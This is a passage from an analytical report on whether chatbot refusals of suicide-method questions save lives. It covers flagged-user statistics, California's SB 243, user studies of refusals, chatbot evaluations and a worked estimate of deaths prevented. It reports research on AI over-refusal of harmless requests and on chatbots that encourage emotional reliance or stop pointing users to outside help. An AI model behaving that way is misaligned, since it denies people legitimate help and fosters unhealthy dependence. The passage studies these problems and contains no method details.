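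The 1.2 million figure does not measure how many people ask about suicide methods. Someone can tell a chatbot that they intend to die without asking how, or ask about a method without revealing any intent. The number of suicidal users who ask about methods could be far below 1.2 million, but we can't work out how far below from this figure.

The estimate also depends on software that searches for rare conversations among a huge number of ordinary ones. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. As an invented example, suppose that 600,000 of 800 million users really express suicidal intent in a week, and that the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.09% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people, 60% of them wrongly. OpenAI's software may do much better, but even a tiny error rate can distort the total. OpenAI warns that its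 estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a higher or lower figure later would not by itself be evidence of a trend.

Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 gives 62.4 million, but that is a count of weeks in which someone was flagged, not of people. A person who talks about suicide in ten different weeks appears ten times. To estimate the number of people in a year, we would need to know how often the average person reappears:

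people in a year = 1.2 million × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which each person appears

| Average weeks per person | People in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.4 million |
| 4 | 15.6 million |
| 12 | 5.2 million |
| 52 | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's post doesn't give that average. The first row is very unlikely because suicidal thoughts often return, and so is the last row, because many crises pass. The yearly number is probably between 3 million and 20 million, but that range is only a guess.

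In the same post, OpenAI reports that 91% of the new model's replies were rated acceptable in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people receive unacceptable replies each week. A reply could also be rated unacceptable without containing method information. The clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which were desirable.

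### What the new laws will reveal

Some laws now require companies to plan for these conversations. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some products, such as customer service bots. The definition may be broad enough to include ChatGPT, though OpenAI could dispute that.

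Under SB 243, an operator can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. As part of the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the protocol's details on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but it doesn't require annual reports on how often that happens.

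From 1 July 2027, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users. The office will post the data online.

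These numbers will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports two million referrals one year and three million the next, it may have gained users, made its detection software more sensitive or repeated the referral more often within a conversation. None of these would mean that more users were suicidal. The law also doesn't require operators to report how often the chatbot declined to give method information, how often it gave it, or what users did next.

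SB 243 forbids operators from including identifiers or personal information about users in their reports, so nobody will be able to link the reports to deaths or tell whether someone who received a referral was alive a month later. The protection is sensible, because a leaked list of people who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could do great harm.

A separate study could still make that link under strict privacy rules. An independent research body could match consenting users' accounts against death records and publish only totals. Coroners could also ask companies for the conversations of people who had died. Those conversations alone would show what chatbots told people who died, but not how many others received the same reply and lived.

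## What refusals cost, and what happens when chatbots withhold details but keep helping

Lawsuits and referral counts reveal very little about the harm refusals may do. A novelist who gets a refusal has nothing to sue over, and a frightened person who gets one may close the app and tell nobody. A policy that saves one person by withholding details could lead to another's death by driving them away from help, so any estimate of the deaths refusals prevent has to account for this harm.

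### People who ask for other reasons

Many people have good reasons to ask about suicide, including some who ask about methods. Most of them can get what they need without the details that would make an attempt more deadly.

| Who asks | What they usually need |
| --- | --- |
| Parents, partners and clinicians making a home safe | Which kinds of things to lock away or remove, and for how long |
| Someone who has just taken something harmful, or a person with them | To call emergency services or a poison centre at once, even if the person feels well |
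| Bereaved relatives | Help with understanding an inquest report, and support |
| Researchers and students | Statistics, trends and published studies |
| Content moderators | How to recognise a dangerous post |
| Writers | A believable character, and how a death affects other people |
| People in distress | To talk about how they feel |

A bare refusal does the most damage in the second case, because the person needs medical treatment and minutes may matter. A suicide helpline is the wrong first call. The chatbot can leave it to the emergency service or poison centre to judge how dangerous the situation is, so it can give the same reply to someone who needs first aid and to someone pretending to need it in order to learn what would kill them.

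Advice on making a home safe is harder to handle, because a list of things to lock away is also, in a sense, a list of methods. But the broad categories that prevention campaigns already publish give a suicidal reader very little information. A chatbot that refused to give them would withhold advice on restricting physical means, which is a better-proven safeguard than restricting information.

A few people do need the details, such as toxicologists, pathologists and some moderators. A chatbot can't check who they are, but they usually have colleagues, textbooks and professional databases, so a refusal does little more than delay them.

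The best evidence on how common innocent queries are comes from about 21 million searches that 657,000 American subscribers to one internet service made between March and May 2006. *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2013) reports that 5,526 of them contained the word "suicide". The researchers sorted 1,314 of the pages that people then opened into 11 categories.

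Entertainment was the largest category, at 30% of the pages. It included an adult website, a novel and its film version, and a car parts shop. Scientific information made up 18%, support or prevention services 15%, and news about particular deaths 11%. About 15% described methods or dealt with overdoses. Wong and colleagues found only two websites that encouraged suicide.

These figures are a rough guide to what people ask chatbots today. The study missed anyone who searched without using the word "suicide", and someone who opens a page about a film may also be at risk. People tell chatbots far more about themselves than they type into a search box, so messages about suicide probably come from people in distress more often than those searches did.

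Still, a filter that reacts only to the word "suicide" would refuse many people for each one it might protect. Suppose 10,000 people mention suicide to a chatbot in a week and, as in the search records, about 15% of them (1,500) ask about methods. The other numbers here are invented. Of those 1,500 people, 300 are at risk of acting. Another 1,200 people are in distress and want to talk but don't ask about methods. The remaining 7,300 want to know about a film, a statistic or a news story.

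| What the filter refuses | People at risk who ask about methods | People in distress who want to talk | Everyone else | Everyone else, per person at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any mention of suicide | 300 | 1,200 | 8,500 | 28 |
| Any question about methods | 300 | 0 | 1,200 | 4 |
| Questions about methods from users who seem to be in danger | 240 | 0 | 120 | 0.5 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the chatbot identifies 80% of the people at risk and wrongly classes 10% of the others who ask about methods as at risk.

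The broadest filter withholds method details from no more people at risk than the second one does. It only adds 7,300 needless refusals and 1,200 refusals to people in distress, the group that refusals could hurt. Today's leading chatbots are much closer to the lower rows, although in the controlled tests some still declined harmless requests for advice.

The choice between the second and third filters is harder. The third refuses 1,080 fewer people but gives details to 60 people at risk. If even one of those 60 died as a result, most people would probably think the third filter was worse, because nearly all of the 1,080 could get what they needed without the details. This is a reason to withhold the most dangerous details from everyone and use signs of danger to decide how to handle the rest of the conversation.

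The displacement objection also applies to innocent users. If a suicidal person can find the same details elsewhere within minutes, so can a nurse or a novelist, and the refusal barely inconveniences them. Refusing hinders innocent users more when the details are hard to find, but it also protects more people. Critics can't consistently claim both that refusing is useless because the information is everywhere and that refusing deprives researchers and writers of it.

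### What a refusal does to someone in distress

People in distress have more to lose from a refusal than a few minutes. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) says chatbots can feel private and non-judgemental, and that instant access removes common barriers such as stigma, cost and language. Someone who chose a chatbot for these reasons may not be willing to tell anyone else.

In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal. Both groups rated the psychological effect of example refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be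 better than the immediate ones.

The averages are close to neutral, but some interviewees described being hurt. One user felt shame when a chatbot told her that she had raised something inappropriate. Another became angry and sad, and felt he was losing a friend. A third felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew that he could. One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

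Some users later changed their minds. The man who had felt he was losing a friend said that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He also pointed out that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user came to accept the refusal as a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help. A third moved to a different chatbot, so people may respond to a refusal by looking elsewhere for support as well as information.

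The study is better evidence of how refusals feel than of what happens when chatbots refuse to give method details. Users described refusals that followed, among other things, a remark about alcohol and ageing that the chatbot mistook for a medical question, a conversation about prayer, and a request for help during an online argument. Tang and colleagues also took their examples mainly from news stories and online complaints, which overrepresent bad experiences.

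*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It argues that a chatbot can leave a distressed person isolated by suddenly ending a therapy-like conversation, and that this psychological harm may increase the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but the paper is conceptual. Nobody seems to have measured whether, or how often, suicidal thoughts become stronger after a refusal.

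### A chatbot that withdraws

A chatbot can also discourage a user without refusing anything. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, responded as a user disclosed more and more risk factors. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client sent seven messages, each revealing one risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event. They put the messages into their own words and rated every reply before sending the next message.

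Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the person to keep talking about the problem. Invitations became rarer as a conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance fell from about 5% at the start to 0.8% by the seventh message. *New Sentio Research*, a summary by Sentio University, one of the two institutions behind the study, calls this the reverse of clinical practice, since asking directly about suicide doesn't plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

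The model did well in other ways. It nearly always expressed empathy and suggested contacting someone, and it became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the user disclosed more. It gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in 41% of replies. The 14% is how often the model encouraged people to continue. People can also carry on without an invitation, so it doesn't measure how often the model stopped them.

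The result is a warning about one model and may not describe the chatbots most people use now. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, which tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, found almost the opposite problem. After the simulated user turned down outside help, 14 of the 17 offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies. The script made this more likely, because the user sometimes said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to withdraw.

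The newer chatbots were much worse at keeping other people involved. All 17 recommended outside help at first, but eight of them stopped after the user said no once in at least half of their conversations. Out of a possible ten user refusals, the least persistent chatbot, Claude Opus 5.5, kept recommending outside help after an average of 0.01, and the most persistent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, after 9.94. Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is close to the emotional reliance that families describe in their lawsuits.

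Gemini 3.7 Flash and the Claude models both fell short of supportive withholding. Once the user had changed the subject, Gemini asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. After the user declined help, the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply but rarely suggested anyone else the user could turn to.

### Do people act on a referral?

A bare refusal often offers no help except a helpline number, which is useful only if people call it. The little evidence from chatbot users is discouraging. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 American adults about a time when they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person said they found the repeated advice frustrating and went to sleep.

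But 60% took some other positive step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Some of them had avoided other people because they feared judgement or did not want to be a burden, so talking to someone was a real change. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through the night until they could call their therapist.

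These results can't show that the conversations caused those steps. The study had no comparison group, and 79% of the respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four had been actively suicidal at the time. People who died after talking to a chatbot couldn't answer the survey, and people harmed by one may have been less willing to.

A Dutch trial provides stronger evidence about what makes suicidal people contact a helpline. About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website. About 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were not very likely to get in touch. When asked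 what was holding them back, they most often answered that their problems weren't serious enough.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, then received a short message that responded to their own reason and quoted a counsellor and someone who had sought help. The other half received the usual general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-message group and 35.7% of the general-advice group used a direct link to the helpline, which is not a significant difference. But people who received the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to make contact later.

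The overall result is more encouraging than the comparison between the groups. About a third of participants used the link, whereas fewer than one in ten visitors normally go to the contact page. Even if nobody who dropped out used it, the figures for the two groups would be 20% and 24%. Both groups answered a question about what was stopping them and then saw a button that led straight to the helpline, and either or both may have helped. The trial's volunteers may also have been more open to help than the average visitor.

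Chatbots rarely ask users what makes it difficult to seek help. In the September 2026 test, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged a user to seek help (2%) did so. The Dutch result suggests that a good answer to the user's reason may add little at first, but asking takes little effort and could reveal a practical problem that the chatbot can solve. One of the users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided the American crisis line because she feared that it would send the police. If she told a chatbot this, it could suggest a friend or a doctor instead of repeating the number.

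Even people who have called a helpline often don't follow its referral to health care. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 people who called the US national lifeline in 2006 and 2007 and were referred to health care by its staff. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed the referral. The share was 77% among callers already in treatment and 26% among the others. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a later review, cites a similar figure of 44% and lists callers' attitudes, cost and the way services are organised as the main barriers.

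Those callers had already chosen to phone a stranger and then talked to a trained person. People who receive a helpline number at the end of a chatbot's refusal have done neither, so fewer of them will probably act on it. A reasonable guess is that 1% to 10% contact the helpline soon afterwards. The number is worth giving even if only a few people in a crisis use it, but it does little for the rest if the conversation stops there.

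### The autonomy of competent adults

Some people who ask about methods are not in a crisis that will soon pass. An adult with an incurable illness may have thought about dying for months and discussed it with their family. On one view, this person has a right to decide when their life ends, and a company that withholds information treats a competent adult like a child. This argument requires only that the choice is theirs, even if it is a bad one. It is strongest where the law already lets some adults choose to die with medical help, as in Canada, the Netherlands and the Australian states.

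The usual reply is that a chatbot can't tell who is competent to decide. *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill's classic defence of letting adults run risks with their own lives, makes an exception for children and for people too agitated to reflect. Suicidal crises are often short, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. If most people who ask are in such a crisis, a refusal protects them from a decision they would not make once it had passed.

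This reply is weaker for terminally ill people, because the research on short crises is mostly about other people. A terminally ill person's wish to die may be stable, and a year's delay may mean a year of suffering. Supporters of refusals therefore have to acknowledge this smaller group and argue that the danger to people in a crisis outweighs the harm to those who are terminally ill.

A second reply is that a company doesn't interfere with anyone's freedom by declining to help, just as a bookshop doesn't ban a manual by declining to stock it. This is true up to a point. The reply is strongest when the details are easy to find elsewhere, because a refusal then hardly limits anyone's choice, but it also hardly protects anyone. A refusal that does keep the details from people also restricts competent adults, and the company has to justify that restriction by the deaths it prevents.

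Laws on assisted dying support giving chatbot users method details less than they might seem to. They usually require clinicians to confirm that the person is eligible, understands the decision and is acting freely. An eligible person who follows this route gets the means from a medical service and doesn't need method details from a chatbot. They may need to know who qualifies, how to apply, what palliative care can offer and how to raise the subject with a doctor. A chatbot that refuses to discuss assisted dying at all would withhold this help without protecting anyone.

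The hardest case is an adult who has a settled wish to die and lives where assisted dying is illegal, or who doesn't meet the criteria. A refusal leaves this person with worse options, and telling them to call a helpline may feel insulting. A chatbot can still discuss the person's reasons honestly, without assuming that the wish must be a symptom, and explain the person's right to refuse treatment. Respect for autonomy is a strong reason for this frankness, but a weaker reason to give method details to everyone who claims to be competent, because a mistaken refusal usually leaves a person time to look elsewhere, while a mistaken answer may leave no time to correct the mistake.

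### Experiments on better replies

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) show why making models refuse less isn't enough, even if bare refusals are the problem. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model then judged whether each reply engaged with the person, and checked it for 29 possible faults, including ignoring distress, giving false information and agreeing with harmful beliefs.

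Most of the eight models rarely refused. Phi-4-mini, a small model, did so most often, refusing or deflecting 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection. Faults were much more common than refusals, so counting only refusals would miss most of what went wrong. In the largest collection, taken from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64%, depending on the model.

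The researchers tried two changes, separately and together. In one, they told the model which themes of suicide or self-harm were present in the post. In the other, they gave it a protocol they had written with clinicians for acknowledging distress, checking the person's immediate safety and connecting them with support, depending on how serious the situation appeared.

| Change | Effect on refusals | Effect on faulty replies |
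| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model what the post disclosed | Fewer in the models that refused most | More in four of the eight models on the Reddit posts, and no significant improvement in the others |
| Giving the model the clinicians' protocol | Fewer in the models that refused most | Fewer in 22 of 24 comparisons |
| Both together | Similar to the protocol alone | Fewer in all 24 comparisons, and down to 2–3% on the Reddit posts |

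A chatbot's replies can get worse even as it refuses less often. After the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B what the Reddit posts disclosed, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its share of faulty replies rose from 56% to 72%. Some models began to invent support services or recommend unsuitable ones, which could be worse for a person in crisis than a short refusal with a working phone number.

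The team also altered two of the models internally to make them refuse less. Refusals fell sharply, but the share of faulty replies rose in five of six comparisons, and the models mentioned the risk of suicide less often. The team then restored some of Phi-4-mini's refusals while leaving the protocol in place. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the model had refused to answer, fewer than 4% of its replies were faulty, compared with about 45% without the protocol. The protocol's benefit therefore came mostly from its instructions on what to do, and only partly from reducing refusals.

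Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the clinicians' protocol and the list of faults rest on similar ideas of a good reply. A model that follows the protocol will therefore tend to score well on the list. The posts were single messages, most of the models were small or old, and no suicidal person received any of the replies. The posts disclosed distress but didn't ask for method details, so the study tested how to support someone more than how to withhold information from them.

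*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), a project by European computer scientists and psychologists, paired each of 8,019 unsafe requests about suicide, violence, weapons, drugs and sexual crimes with a supportive refusal. A good refusal had four parts: a kind but clear "no", a small step to calm the situation, details of outside help and a hopeful closing line.

They tried teaching this to the model Qwen 3.5 27B by describing the approach in the system prompt and, separately, by training the model on 7,019 of the examples. The table gives the results for 500 other requests, scored by a larger model that agreed moderately well with two human raters.

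| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Supportive prompt | Trained on the examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused the request | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Gave details of outside help | 65% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Use of psychological techniques (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Relevance to the request (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Overall score (0 to 100) | 72 | 92 | 83 |

The prompt did better overall than the training, raising the overall score by 28% and producing replies more relevant to what the person had asked. The trained model nearly always refused and gave a referral, but it often used a standard crisis reply that did not fit. It answered some factual questions as if they were emergencies and sometimes replied to a victim or a witness as if they were planning harm.

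The training examples probably explain this, since all 8,019 requests shared just 14 handwritten replies. A stock reply to a painful and specific message may feel as dismissive as a bare refusal.

Refusals can become kinder without becoming more accurate. On a separate test of harmless requests that look dangerous and similarly worded unsafe ones, the supportive prompt raised refusals of the unsafe requests from 59% to 79%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless ones from 13% to 24%. The trained model refused only 4% of the harmless requests, but it also refused just 17% of the unsafe ones. Most of that test has nothing to do with suicide, so the percentages don't show how either version would treat a nurse or a bereaved parent.

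Both projects suggest that a chatbot can decline a request, or respond to a disclosure, and still write something useful. Developers can get much of the improvement from written instructions, without training a new model, which matters for games and companion apps that use someone else's model. But better-written replies may not change what people do. The Dutch messages were also carefully written, and they did not increase immediate use of the helpline.

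### Separating the details from the conversation

The harms described in this section come mainly from ending the conversation or making it less helpful, while the benefits of a refusal come mainly from withholding method details. People who argue about refusals often treat withholding details and withdrawing help as one choice. The table uses invented numbers to show how misleading that can be. Each figure is the number of deaths among 1,000 at-risk people who ask about methods.

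| | The conversation ends | The conversation continues, with support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot gives the details | 20 | 18 |
| The chatbot withholds the details | 17 (bare refusal) | 14 (supportive withholding) |

Withholding the details prevents four deaths (18 − 14) if the conversation continues either way, and continuing the conversation prevents three (17 − 14) if the chatbot withholds the details either way. But comparing a bare refusal with a supportive direct answer shows a difference of only one death (18 − 17), which may lead someone to conclude that withholding details hardly matters. Real comparisons could easily mislead in this way, because direct answers often come with a referral too.

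Now suppose that ending the conversation does more harm, so 19 people die after a bare refusal instead of 17. A bare refusal then leads to one more death than a supportive direct answer, even though withholding the details still prevents four deaths when the conversation continues. Evidence that blunt refusals hurt people therefore doesn't show that chatbots should give the details.

The best argument for ending the conversation is that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. The longer the chatbot continues, the more chances it has to reveal what it withheld at first or to encourage the user to rely on it.

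The table gives some idea of how much leakage would matter. If a share p of the people who receive supportive withholding eventually get the details anyway, and then face the same risk as people who got a supportive direct answer,

deaths = 14 + 4p

If the chatbot leaked the details to one person in five, deaths would rise from 14 to 14.8. Supportive withholding would lose its advantage over a bare refusal only if the leak reached 75% of people. If a bare refusal led to only 15 deaths, the conversation would have a smaller benefit, and a leak to one person in four would cancel it out. Continuing the conversation is therefore worth the risk only if the chatbot still withholds the details after many messages.

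No study has measured deaths for any cell of the table. An ethical trial could compare only the two replies in the bottom row, a bare refusal and supportive withholding. The Dutch trial recruited 1,222 participants from a single website in two months. A trial of that size would be far too small to measure an effect on deaths, but it could show whether supportive withholding leads people to contact someone more often, or to feel less suicidal intent an hour later, than a bare refusal does.

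## An estimate of deaths prevented, with its assumptions

No ethical trial could give people in a crisis information about suicide methods, so the number of deaths prevented by withholding it has to be calculated. The calculation multiplies figures from very different kinds of research, and some of those figures are little better than guesses. It is still useful because it shows which guesses matter and what would have to be true for refusals to prevent many deaths, prevent hardly any, or cause some.

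### The formula

deaths prevented = N × q × b × (1 − e) × (f1 − k × f0)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | People at risk who ask a chatbot for method information in a year | 100,000 |
| q | Share of them who would attempt suicide if they had the information | 5% |
| b | Share of requests the chatbot blocks | 90% |
| e | Share of refused users who find the same information elsewhere in time to use it | 80% |
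| f1 | Case fatality of attempts made with the information | 20% |
| k | Share of those would-be attempters who still make an attempt without it | 80% |
| f0 | Case fatality of the attempts made without it | 10% |

The last pair of brackets gives the difference a refusal makes to the risk of death for someone who would have attempted suicide with the information but never gets it. Their risk of death with the information is f1. Without it, they make an attempt with probability k, and that attempt is fatal with probability f0.

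A refusal makes no difference to people who get an answer despite the safeguards or find the same information elsewhere. People who already knew the answer also count in e, because a refusal keeps no new information from them.

### A worked example

The values in the table are illustrative round numbers and don't describe any real chatbot. They give

100,000 × 5% × 90% × (1 − 80%) × (20% − 80% × 10%) = 108 deaths prevented

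| What happens to the 5,000 who would make an attempt with the information | Attempts | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot answers 500 of them anyway | 500 | 100 |
| It refuses 3,600 who find the information elsewhere | 3,600 | 720 |
| It refuses 900 who don't find it | 720 | 72 |
| Total with refusals | 4,820 | 892 |
| Total if the chatbot answered everyone | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In this estimate, refusals prevent about one in nine deaths but fewer than one in 25 attempts. Two thirds of the people saved (72 of 108) still attempt suicide but survive because the attempt is less deadly.

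The result changes a lot with e. Refusals prevent 270 deaths if half of the refused users find the information elsewhere, and 27 if 95% do.

### What the evidence says about each input

Evidence fixes none of the seven inputs. It sets rough bounds on some of them and leaves the others to guesswork.

N is a guess, because OpenAI's weekly estimate doesn't show how many users ask about methods. If a million people asked, the estimate would rise from 108 deaths prevented to 1,080, but the benefit per person would stay the same.

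Surveys give loose bounds on q. The US health agency SAMHSA (2026) estimates that 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million made an attempt. That means about 17% of those with serious thoughts attempted suicide that year. Among first-year university students in New Zealand, the share was 7.4%, according to *Prevalence and associations of lifetime, 12-month, and 30-day suicidal thoughts and behaviours*. People who ask about methods may be closer to acting than the average person with such thoughts, so the example's 5% looks low.

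However, q and f1 have to use the same definition of an attempt. Surveys count any act that the person regards as an attempt, and fewer than 2% of those acts are fatal. An f1 of 20% makes sense only for a narrower group of more dangerous acts. Combining the survey's 17% with a case fatality of 20% would mean that more than 3% of the people who ask die within a year. That is higher than the 2% that Lynch (2014) assumed in *Population Health Outcome Models in Suicide* for people who had just survived an attempt.

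It is safer to check q × f1, the yearly risk of death among people who ask and get the information, which is 1% in the example. Singichetti and colleagues report 48,824 suicides in the United States in 2024, about 0.35% of the number of adults with serious suicidal thoughts. People who ask about methods are probably at higher risk, but most haven't just made an attempt, so their risk is likely between 0.35% and 2%.

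Controlled tests bound b more firmly than any other input is bounded. The example's 90% is at the top of the plausible range for companies' own apps. If b is instead 70%, the best single estimate from those tests, refusals would prevent 84 deaths.

The value of e is a guess, because no study has followed refused users to see what they find. It depends on whether their search succeeds and how long it takes. Suppose 90% would find the details eventually. By the less favourable of the phone-survey estimates, severe intent would pass within five minutes for about 3% of people and within an hour for 28%. A five-minute search would then make e about 87%, with 69 deaths prevented, and an hour's search would make it about 65%, with 190 prevented. These estimates of deaths prevented are too high if the intent returns the next evening, when the person already has the information.

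Hospital and death records bound f0 and f1 only loosely, because they show how often attempts are fatal but not what the person knew. There is no direct evidence on k. But the three together determine something that researchers have measured for physical restrictions:

substitution share = k × f0 ÷ f1

In the example, the substitution share is 8% ÷ 20%, or 40%, which is at the upper end of the usual range for restrictions on common and very deadly methods. The share could be higher for information, since suicide-related internet use seems no more common among people who die than among people who survive an attempt. If f1 were no higher than f0, the substitution share would equal k, or 80%, and refusals would prevent deaths only by preventing attempts.

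### Which inputs matter most

In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their values in the example. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Input | Range, from least to most favourable | Deaths prevented | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 10,000 to 1 million | 11 to 1,080 | Guesswork |
| q | 2% to 10% | 43 to 216 | Loosely bounded |
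| b | 50% to 90% | 60 to 108 | Bounded by tests |
| e | 95% to 50% | 27 to 270 | Guesswork |
| f1 | 10% to 30% | 18 to 198 | Loosely bounded |
| k | 100% to 60% | 90 to 126 | Guesswork |
| f0 | 20% to 5% | 36 to 144 | Loosely bounded |

Apart from N, the result depends most on e and f1. It hardly matters whether 60% or 100% of people still make an attempt, as long as their attempts are much less deadly.

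The inputs could also all be wrong together. The ranges considered here are 0.35% to 2% for the yearly risk of death, 50% to 90% for the blocked share, 50% to 95% for e, and 5% to 80% for the substitution share. Across these ranges, the number of deaths that refusals prevent per 100,000 people who ask runs from about two, with all four inputs at their least favourable, to about 855, with all four at their most favourable.

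Neither extreme is likely. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each value is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. The estimate then has a 90% chance of falling between about 7 and 205 deaths prevented per 100,000 people, with a median of 39. The worked example's 108 is therefore on the optimistic side.

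About half of the uncertainty in this calculation comes from e, about a quarter from the risk of death, about a fifth from the substitution share, and only 3% from the blocked share. Most research on chatbots and suicide measures how chatbots reply, so even perfect research of that kind would barely narrow the estimate. A study of what people do in the hour after a refusal would narrow it much more.

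### When refusals would cost lives

The result is negative when k × f0 is larger than f1. In the example, this happens if attempts without the information have a case fatality above 25%. At 40%, refusals would add 108 deaths instead of preventing 108.

This could happen if people asked about a method that seldom kills and, after a refusal, turned to a deadlier one. Barber and Miller (2014) discuss the same danger for physical restrictions in *Reducing a Suicidal Person’s Access to Lethal Means of Suicide* and call it possible but "unsubstantiated". It could also happen if refused users did something more dangerous than they realised.

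Refusals can reduce deaths overall even if they harm some people. Suppose part of the group asks about a method with a case fatality of 2%, and after a refusal 80% of them make an attempt with a case fatality of 10%. Their risk rises by six percentage points, while the risk for everyone else falls by 12, as in the example. Refusals would increase deaths overall only if they raised the risk for more than two thirds of the people affected.

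That seems unlikely, partly because someone who wants details of a method can often use it without them. But a low f1 is quite plausible, since most suicidal acts are not fatal, and a low f1 leaves little room for a refusal to help. Answering only the questions that seem less dangerous wouldn't solve the problem. That would require knowing what each person would otherwise do, and users could tell which methods are deadlier from which questions the chatbot answered.

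### The break-even test for bare refusals

The formula counts only the effect of the missing information. A bare refusal might also increase a person's risk by making them feel rejected or by ending a conversation that was helping. In the example, the chatbot refuses 90,000 people and prevents 108 deaths:

108 ÷ 90,000 = 0.12%, or about 1 in 830

Bare refusals would cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the average refused user's risk of death by more than about 1 in 330, assuming half of refused users find the information elsewhere. If 95% do, the threshold falls to about 1 in 3,300.

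Without any such harm, 0.88% of the 90,000 people would die within the year, compared with 1% if the chatbot had answered them. A harm that increased their risk by about 14% would therefore cancel the benefit. The benefit would also disappear if only one refused user in 83 stopped looking for help and became ten percentage points more likely to die as a result.

No study has measured this harm. In one survey, 32 users rated the psychological effect of refusals as close to neutral on average, which is some reason to doubt that the harm is so large. But deaths would depend on the few worst reactions, which such a small survey could easily miss. A trial would need about 100,000 people in each group to detect a difference between 0.88% and 1%.

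If a chatbot refuses too broadly, a smaller added risk per refused person is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose that for every person at risk who asks about methods, four others are in distress and only want to talk, and a crude filter refuses 90% of both groups. It would refuse 450,000 people and still prevent only 108 deaths, so the gain would disappear if being refused raised each person's risk of death by about 1 in 4,200.

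Supportive withholding has a better chance of passing the test, because it keeps the conversation going and can help people even when withholding the details doesn't protect them. In the example, 3,600 people who would make an attempt find the information elsewhere after a refusal. If a supportive reply prevented 5% of them from making an attempt, it would save another 36 lives. If it prevented 15%, it would save 108, as many as withholding the details does. Nobody knows whether a chatbot's reply can have this effect.

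### A ceiling from death investigations

Records of people who died can be used to check the estimate without knowing N or q. In the worked example, refusals prevent 108 deaths, and 820 people still die after getting the information from the chatbot or another source. That is about 13 deaths prevented for every 100 such deaths that still happen.

In the British inquest study of young people, between 3.9% and 12.5% of deaths could count as search-related. The same shares of the 48,824 American suicides in 2024 would be about 1,900 to 6,100 deaths. The table uses those numbers to estimate how many deaths refusals could prevent in the United States each year.

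| Refused users who find the information elsewhere | Prevented per 100 deaths that follow a search | Ceiling if 3.9% of deaths count | Ceiling if 12.5% count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 49 | 930 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 13 | 250 | 800 |
| 95% | 3 | 50 | 170 |

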